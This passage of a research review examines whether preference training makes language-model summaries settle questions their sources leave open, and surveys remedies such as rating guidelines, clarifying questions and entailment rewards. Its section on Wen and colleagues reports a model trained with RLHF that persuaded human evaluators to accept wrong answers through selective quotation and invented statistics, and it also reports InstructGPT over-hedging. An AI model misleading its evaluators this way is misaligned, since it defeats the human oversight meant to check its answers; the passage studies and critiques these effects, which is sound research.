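Choi and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They compared versions of GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, on summaries of Reddit posts. The starting version had only supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Two others were trained further on the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, one with DPO and one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They also trained a version with their own method, which uses no human ratings.

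They scored faithfulness with AlignScore and an older metric, FactCC. Higher scores are better on both. They generated summaries with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step, and with beam search, which keeps several likely partial summaries (here six) and continues each of them.

| Version of GPT-J | AlignScore, beam | AlignScore, greedy | FactCC, beam | FactCC, greedy | Response ratio, beam |
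|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.2 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 81% |
| PPO, human preferences | 83.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 100% |
| DPO, human preferences | 88.1 | 82.6 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 98% |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 91.6 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 59.4 | 99.9% |

With beam search, both kinds of training on human preferences made the summaries less faithful, PPO much more than DPO. But the response ratio, apparently the share of posts for which a version produced a summary, was only 81% for the supervised version. If that version failed on the harder posts, its average overstates its faithfulness. Greedy decoding gives a fairer comparison because every version responded to more than 99% of posts. With greedy decoding, PPO still scores lower than the supervised version, by 7.7 points on AlignScore and 6.0 on FactCC, while DPO's scores barely change (1.0 lower on AlignScore and 0.6 higher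 on FactCC).

The evidence for the fifth premise therefore comes mostly from the PPO version, which Choi and colleagues downloaded from CarperAI, an open-source group. They trained the DPO version themselves with their own settings, including a β of 0.5, at which the formula predicts modest changes. A smaller β in the PPO run could explain why PPO changed the model more, but so could many other differences between the two training runs.

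Another of their experiments suggests that DPO was unlikely to lower faithfulness much in this setup, whatever the raters preferred. The researchers trained a version of the model to prefer nearly random summaries, which averaged about 25 on AlignScore, over the model's own beam-search summaries, which averaged 89. This lowered its score only to 87.6. The small drop after training on human preferences is therefore only weak evidence that raters' preferences do little harm.

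Choi and colleagues' own method reverses those pairs. For each post, the model's beam-search summary is the winner and a nearly random one is the loser, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. With beam search, AlignScore rose by 2.4 points and FactCC by 7.9 over the supervised version. DPO can therefore raise faithfulness or slightly lower it, depending on the pairs. The method raised AlignScore by 4.3 points for Mistral 7B, another small model, but by only 0.4 for Llama 2 7B. When the researchers repeated the procedure over several rounds, the summaries increasingly copied sentences from the posts, as OpenAI's "smart copiers" did in 2019.

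People seemed to prefer the more faithful summary when the difference was large. The researchers had people choose between their method's summary and the DPO version's for 100 posts. For 50 posts, only their method's summary scored above 0.5 on AlignScore (here on a scale from 0 to 1), and for the other 50, only the DPO version's did. People chose the higher-scoring summary 69 times. That counts against the third premise, but a gap this large may reflect obvious errors more than plausible guesses.

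Neither metric measures how many of the errors settled an open question. A model loses points for confusing two names, and may also lose them for a faithful paraphrase in words far from the source's. One example in the paper comes close to settling an open question. A 19-year-old writes about a friend who kissed her and then said she wasn't his type, and she asks what he wants from her. The DPO version's summary adds that she doesn't know what she wants from him either, which the lines quoted in the paper don't mention. The addition is a plausible guess about someone in her position. This is a single case, and the researchers chose it to show the advantage of their own method.

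### Convincing answers about long passages

Preference training could also change how hard unsupported statements are to catch, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For each question, Llama 2 7B chose between a right and a wrong answer and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes per question to decide whether the choice was right.

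The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. The other had learned from people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of task.

| Measure | Chatbot Arena reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that evaluators approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
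| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The model's answers were hardly more correct after training, yet evaluators approved more of them. Evaluators used the full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, so they were not simply checking less. The trained model contradicted itself less often and quoted selectively from the passage. It also made up more convincing evidence, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

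But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that both reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The language model itself received a passage cut to a few hundred tokens. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer, so in most cases the model could only guess and then argue for its guess.

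They then reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time both models saw the full passage, the language model was the newer Llama 3.1, and it had to give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall.

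This is a serious objection to Wen and colleagues' claim that standard training made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate, but it does not refute the whole result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other reward model, so the remaining wrong answers could still have been more convincing than before training. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them assess an argument.

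The flawed setup is still informative about open questions, although neither team was studying them. The full passages settled the questions, so a wrong answer was an ordinary error. The shortened passages usually left them open, but the model had to choose one of two answers and couldn't say that the passage didn't settle the matter. Training then rewarded whichever argument a reward model scored highest without access to the source. Reward models for summaries do receive the source, which should limit the problem. But the specialised reward models that Franzone and colleagues tested were little better than chance at picking the more faithful of two summaries. If a reward model can't distinguish a plausible guess from a supported statement, giving it the source may not help much when the source leaves a question open.

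### Invented information in InstructGPT

The results for InstructGPT seem to suggest that preference training makes the habit less common. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark invented information in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where everything in the output should come from the input. The labelers found it in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

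This comparison covers two stages of training, because InstructGPT had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The supervised stage could have produced the whole improvement, or preference training could have added to it or undone some of it. The 21% also includes only the inventions that labelers noticed. If preference training replaced crude inventions with plausible guesses, the measured rate would fall by more than the true one.

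Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first in the training comparisons, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT's outputs still contained less invented information than GPT-3's, so giving truthfulness lower priority during training did not cancel the gains from the whole procedure.

Preference training can also make a model hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty, and the reward model then learned to favour outputs that hedge.

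That is the same process as in the fifth premise, with the opposite preference. It also differs from the reversal Zhou and colleagues found, in which a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF used more confident phrases than doubtful ones. The labelers' instructions may matter more than the training method. Neither result shows whether a model keeps the hedges in a source, though, since it can be cautious in its own answers and still drop "possible" from a doctor's note.

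### Other possible causes

A model may settle open questions for reasons unrelated to raters. Belem and colleagues, who measured how often models change the certainty of a claim, suggest that later training stages may favour responses that seem fluent, helpful and decisive. They present this as one hypothesis among several and write that existing studies "do not establish post-training as the cause". Their five main models had all been tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment included no version from before that tuning.

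Models may instead learn the habit from the summaries people write for supervised fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-J extra training on such summaries, without any preferences, its AlignScore with beam search fell from 89.2 to 87.3, a larger drop than DPO on human preferences caused. The extra training lowered AlignScore on both datasets for two of the three models tested, but raised it on both for Llama 2. GPT-J's FactCC score fell 2.7 points with beam search but rose 3.6 points with greedy decoding.

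The difference between the two datasets also fits this explanation. GPT-J scored 89.2 on Reddit posts but only 64.0 on BBC articles. The BBC summaries it learned from often contain true information that is missing from the article. But the articles differ from Reddit posts in many other ways, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

Flawed training summaries could explain why a model has the habit before preference training, but they don't explain why faithfulness fell further under PPO, because both versions of GPT-J had learned from the same kind of human-written summaries. Flawed summaries and preference training could also work together, since preference training can make a habit more common only if the model already has it.

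Models may also drop hedges because they learned to do so from the journalism in their pretraining text. When Belem and colleagues asked for a news version of a scientific finding, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted phrases such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's "We find" and changed the certainty of far fewer findings. But models also changed the certainty of many findings when asked only to paraphrase, which doesn't call for a journalist's style.

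The researchers tested another explanation, that a model makes a claim sound more certain when it already treats the claim as true. They asked models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the pattern.

Length is harder to separate from preference training because training can change it. In an invented example, each sentence of a summary has a 5% chance of settling an open question, so a three-sentence summary has a 14% chance of settling at least one, and a five-sentence summary has a 23% chance. If raters like longer summaries, as OpenAI's labelers did, training on their choices could lengthen summaries from three sentences to five and raise the share that settle a question from 14% to 23%. This could happen even if no rater preferred a settled answer and the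 model guessed no more often per sentence. Researchers could detect this effect by comparing summaries of equal length from before and after training. Choi and colleagues partly limited the problem by capping summaries at 50 tokens, but the PPO version could still have written longer summaries than the supervised one within that limit.

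## Ways to stop rewarding unsupported readings

A developer who wants fewer additions like the "because" in the parking garage summary can change how raters judge summaries, what they compare, or where the reward comes from. Prompting a model to preserve the source's level of certainty also helps, but it doesn't change what training rewards.

### Asking about support on its own

A rater who gives only an overall verdict can forgive an invented threat because the rest of the summary is clear. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) asked raters four yes-or-no questions about each summary of a BBC article: whether it was comprehensible, whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured the main idea and whether it was concise. Raters had to answer "no" for even a slight deviation and give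 any unsupported phrase. Summary A would probably fail only the question about support, and raters would give "threatening to quit" as the unsupported phrase.

In answer to separate questions, raters found that 63% of the journalists' own summaries captured the main idea, but that the articles fully supported only 24% of them. A single score would have hidden this difference. Support was still hard to judge, and all three raters gave the same answer for only 60% of summaries.

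The instructions draw on earlier guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which divide the task into two stages. The rater first reads the summary without the source and decides whether all of it is understandable. The rater then sees the source and checks whether it would be accurate to put "according to the news article" before the summary. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters who can see it may use it to fill in what an unclear summary leaves out.

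But these guidelines also let raters remove a source from their queue by flagging it as too short and ambiguous to judge. A rater might well flag Dana and Sam's two messages. Removing such sources, like removing ambiguous sentences as Koupaee and colleagues recommend, makes ratings more consistent but discards the cases that leave the most room for guessing. With a label such as "the source does not say", raters could keep these cases and record what is wrong with a summary that guesses.

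Guidelines for clinical summaries come close to having this label. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a set that separates facts the hospital record contradicts from facts it doesn't support. The guidelines allow general advice, such as taking medication as prescribed. Where names or dates were removed from the record for privacy, annotators must treat the blanks as missing information and not guess what was there. Under these rules, Dana's threat is unsupported but not contradicted. None of these studies tested whether raters who use such a label go on to prefer summaries that leave questions open.

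Raters also need to judge small enough pieces of text. *Averaging Bias* warns that if people pass long, mostly correct summaries despite a few errors, models trained on their labels may learn to write such summaries. Even a sentence can be too large. When the researchers split sentences into single claims, they found some unsupported claims in sentences that people had labelled faithful. Raters could easily miss the "because" in the garage summary in the same way.

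Some claims will remain debatable. *VeriTrail* (2025) let annotators mark when they were unsure. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, on the 56% of claims where nobody did, and lower on the rest. Some disagreements were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in interpretation, so marks of uncertainty can show which claims need another look but not which annotator is right.

### Showing the evidence

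Checking every claim takes time. Ding and colleagues found while building VeriGray that annotators spent most of that time looking for the relevant part of the document, so their tool highlighted likely evidence for each sentence. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) measured how much time precise evidence saves by having three annotators check 255 claims from each of three summarization systems. The annotators took 31 seconds per claim when the system cited a whole passage, 14 seconds when it cited a specific stretch of text, and 9 seconds with the paper's own system, which links each claim to an even shorter stretch.

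Highlighting supporting facts can speed up checking without making it stricter. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The highlights saved them about 15 seconds per answer but made them more likely to accept it. The paper estimates that highlights still improve accuracy overall, presumably because most answers people check are right.

This could be a serious problem with plausible guesses, which usually start from a hint in the source. If a tool highlights "I can't keep doing both jobs" beside Dana's supposed threat, the rater may mistake that hint for proof.

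### Judging a reply by what follows

In ordinary preference comparisons, raters see only the next reply, so they give a chatbot little credit for asking what a user meant. A clarifying question looks like a delay next to a direct answer that seems complete. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one interpretation. Their double-turn method continues the conversation before raters choose between replies.

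Suppose five people ask how long a football match lasts. Three mean soccer and two mean American football. The model could reply "90 minutes" or "Soccer or American football?"

With ordinary labels, the three soccer fans choose the guess because they see it as a complete answer to the question they meant. The guess then wins the majority vote, even if the other two raters prefer the clarifying question.

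With the double-turn method, all five answer the clarifying question and see what the model says next. The soccer fans get "90 minutes" and the others get "60 minutes". Each of the model's first replies then receives the score

score = people who end up with the answer they expected / people who asked

The direct answer scores 3/5 and the clarifying question 5/5, so the question wins. If all five had meant soccer, both replies would score 5/5, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions. After a poor question, such as "Men's or women's?", the model would still have to guess the sport. If it guessed soccer, the question would also score 3/5 and lose the tie to the direct answer.

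The researchers used language models to simulate the users. They tested the method on 1,960 short factual questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a model gives the answers that different users expect and fall when it gives others.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
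| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the versions that always ask, double-turn preferences added 4.4 to 5.6 points over the ordinary reward model. But the gain was larger on questions with only one answer (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0). The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and the researchers removed only replies that contained it, so the remaining replies may have given the model useful hints even when there was nothing to clarify.

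The method was also weak at teaching a model when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

### When a question is worth its cost

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied this decision using dialogues about shopping. A customer might ask, "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model can name an item or ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one and pays 0.1 per question, so its average reward is

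2 × (share of right answers) − 1 − 0.1 × (average number of questions)

A question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that settles which jacket is right scores 0.9. With only one possible jacket, answering immediately scores 1 and asking first scores 0.9.

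The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the cart. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it received when told to always answer immediately.

The researchers then trained the model to imitate an ideal questioner with access to the customer's intended item, which raised the model's reward to 0.938. Further training with two existing reinforcement learning methods lowered it slightly, to 0.926 and 0.918. The researchers' own method, BACE, kept the trained model fixed and taught a small added component to choose between a question and an answer written by the model, earning a reward of 0.940. Its main advantage over imitation was in the 48 hardest cases, where it asked the right number of questions 83% of the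 time, compared with 67% for imitation.

This task is much easier than recognising an open question in a text. The model received a list of every item the customer might mean, and the list contained only one item whenever no question was needed. The scripted customer also always knew the answer. Someone who wants a summary of Dana's messages may not know whether Dana plans to leave, so asking them would not resolve the question.

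The double-turn principle could still apply to summaries if raters judged each one against every reading the source allows, though neither study tested this. Summary A would serve readers well if Dana was about to quit but mislead them if Dana wanted help, while summary B would be accurate in both cases.

### Training on corrected summaries

Developers can also create preference pairs without asking raters to choose. Seethakantha and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B summarize hospital stays for patients. A detector marked statements that the record didn't support, and the model revised them until the detector found no more or the process reached a set limit. The researchers then trained the model with DPO, using the revised summaries as the preferred responses and the originals as the rejected ones. Choi and colleagues also created pairs automatically, but without a detector.

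Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which version had written each summary.

| Version | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on the corrected pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on the corrected pairs removed two-thirds of the unsupported facts but none of the contradictions. This is encouraging, because a summary that settles an open question adds an unsupported claim that usually doesn't contradict the source. But the counts are small, and the unsupported facts also include plain inventions, such as a procedure that isn't in the record.

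Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries more than doubled the number of unsupported facts. Clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in the record given to the model, much as BBC journalists add facts that aren't in the article.

The method can only correct errors that its detector finds. The best results came from pairs made with MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the summary to those in the record. MedCAT could catch a diagnosis that isn't in the record, but it might miss a summary that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", because both contain the same term.

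### Feedback in several parts

Another option is to have a language model score different qualities separately. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by 13 models and scored them in four ways. The first two gave each summary a single overall score, one using a small judge model and the other a large one. The third gave separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The fourth calculated these three scores by checking each sentence and each key fact. They then used DPO to train a version of Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs from each kind of feedback, and people evaluated 70 summaries from each version.

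| Feedback used in training | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| One score, small judge | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| One score, large judge | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three scores, large judge | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Three scores, checked piece by piece | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

Separate scores alone didn't make the summaries more faithful than a single score from the same judge. The summaries became more faithful when the judge also checked each sentence. Adding a question about source support to the rating form may therefore help little if raters still answer it from a general impression.

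The way the scores are combined also matters. Song and colleagues averaged the three scores, and a summary could win if its average was at least 80%. A four-sentence summary with one invented sentence scores 75% for faithfulness, but if it scores 90% on each of the other two qualities, its average is 85% and it can still win. Requiring full support before comparing anything else would prevent this, but it would also discard many useful summaries over small errors.

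A reward model can also fail to learn from good feedback. When the researchers used the same feedback to train a reward model and then applied PPO, an automatic measure of faithfulness fell from 86.4% to 84.2%. With DPO, it rose to 93.1%. They suspect that the reward model couldn't assess summaries accurately, though the PPO setup differed in other ways.

### Rewarding entailment

Roit and colleagues replaced human preference with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that an article implies its summary. Their reward was

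(1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) − α × drift

The drift term works as in ordinary RLHF, and a larger α gives it more weight. With α at 0.1, raters judged 57% of the trained model's summaries to be fully supported by the articles, up from 27% after supervised training alone. The share that captured the main idea rose from 62% to 78%, and the share that were concise rose from 35% to 61%.

The entailment model accepted 95% of the trained model's summaries, but raters, by majority vote, found something unsupported in 39 of 100. In 28 of these, it was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, so training did not discourage them. A plausible guess such as "their son Johnny" could survive training in the same way.

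### Copying, hedging and lost detail

The main objection to these rewards is that a model can earn them without becoming a better summarizer, by copying the source, leaving out anything risky or hedging every claim. OpenAI's "smart copiers" of 2019 show that models do learn to copy. The three studies measured some of these effects.

| Study | Copying | Information kept | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
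| Roit and colleagues | Share of summary words found in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but copied stretches stayed very short | Length fell from about 22 words to 18, but more summaries captured the main idea | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | Score for new wording hardly changed with DPO (0.70 to 0.69) | Coverage of key facts rose from 64% to 70% | Not measured |
| Seethakantha and colleagues | Not measured | Clinicians' average relevance score rose from 3.2 to 3.9 | Not measured |

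How much a model copies from its source seems to depend on the training method. In Song and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning on the most faithful summaries lowered the score for new wording from 0.70 to 0.56, while DPO left it almost unchanged. Rewarding faithfulness alone with DPO also lowered coverage by only about half a percentage point on the automatic measure, compared with nine points for rewarding conciseness alone.

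Training removes some detail from the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, as when "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13, it had used a broader description. Leaving out an unsupported detail is better than inventing one, but a reader may want to know why the police arrested someone. The smallest model they trained dropped much more, and its summaries were about half as long as the journalists'.

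None of the three studies measured hedging, the effect most relevant to open questions. Weaker claims are easier to support, so rewarding support alone could teach a model to add "may" even where the source is definite. InstructGPT hedged too much after its labelers rewarded humility. Researchers could check for excess hedging by measuring whether summaries express more or less certainty than their sources, as Belem and colleagues did for rewrites.

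### Open questions or invented facts

The two studies of clarifying questions tested ambiguity directly, but the ambiguity was in the user's question, and there was a right answer to find. The studies of corrected pairs, feedback in parts and entailment rewards used source texts but counted unsupported statements of every kind. The earlier tests of distributional reward models used chatbot replies, not summaries.

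Of the remedies tried on summaries, the detector-guided pairs have the most relevant result, because the summaries had fewer unsupported facts but not fewer contradictions. But the clinicians didn't note whether the original summary had guessed at something the record left open or made something up.
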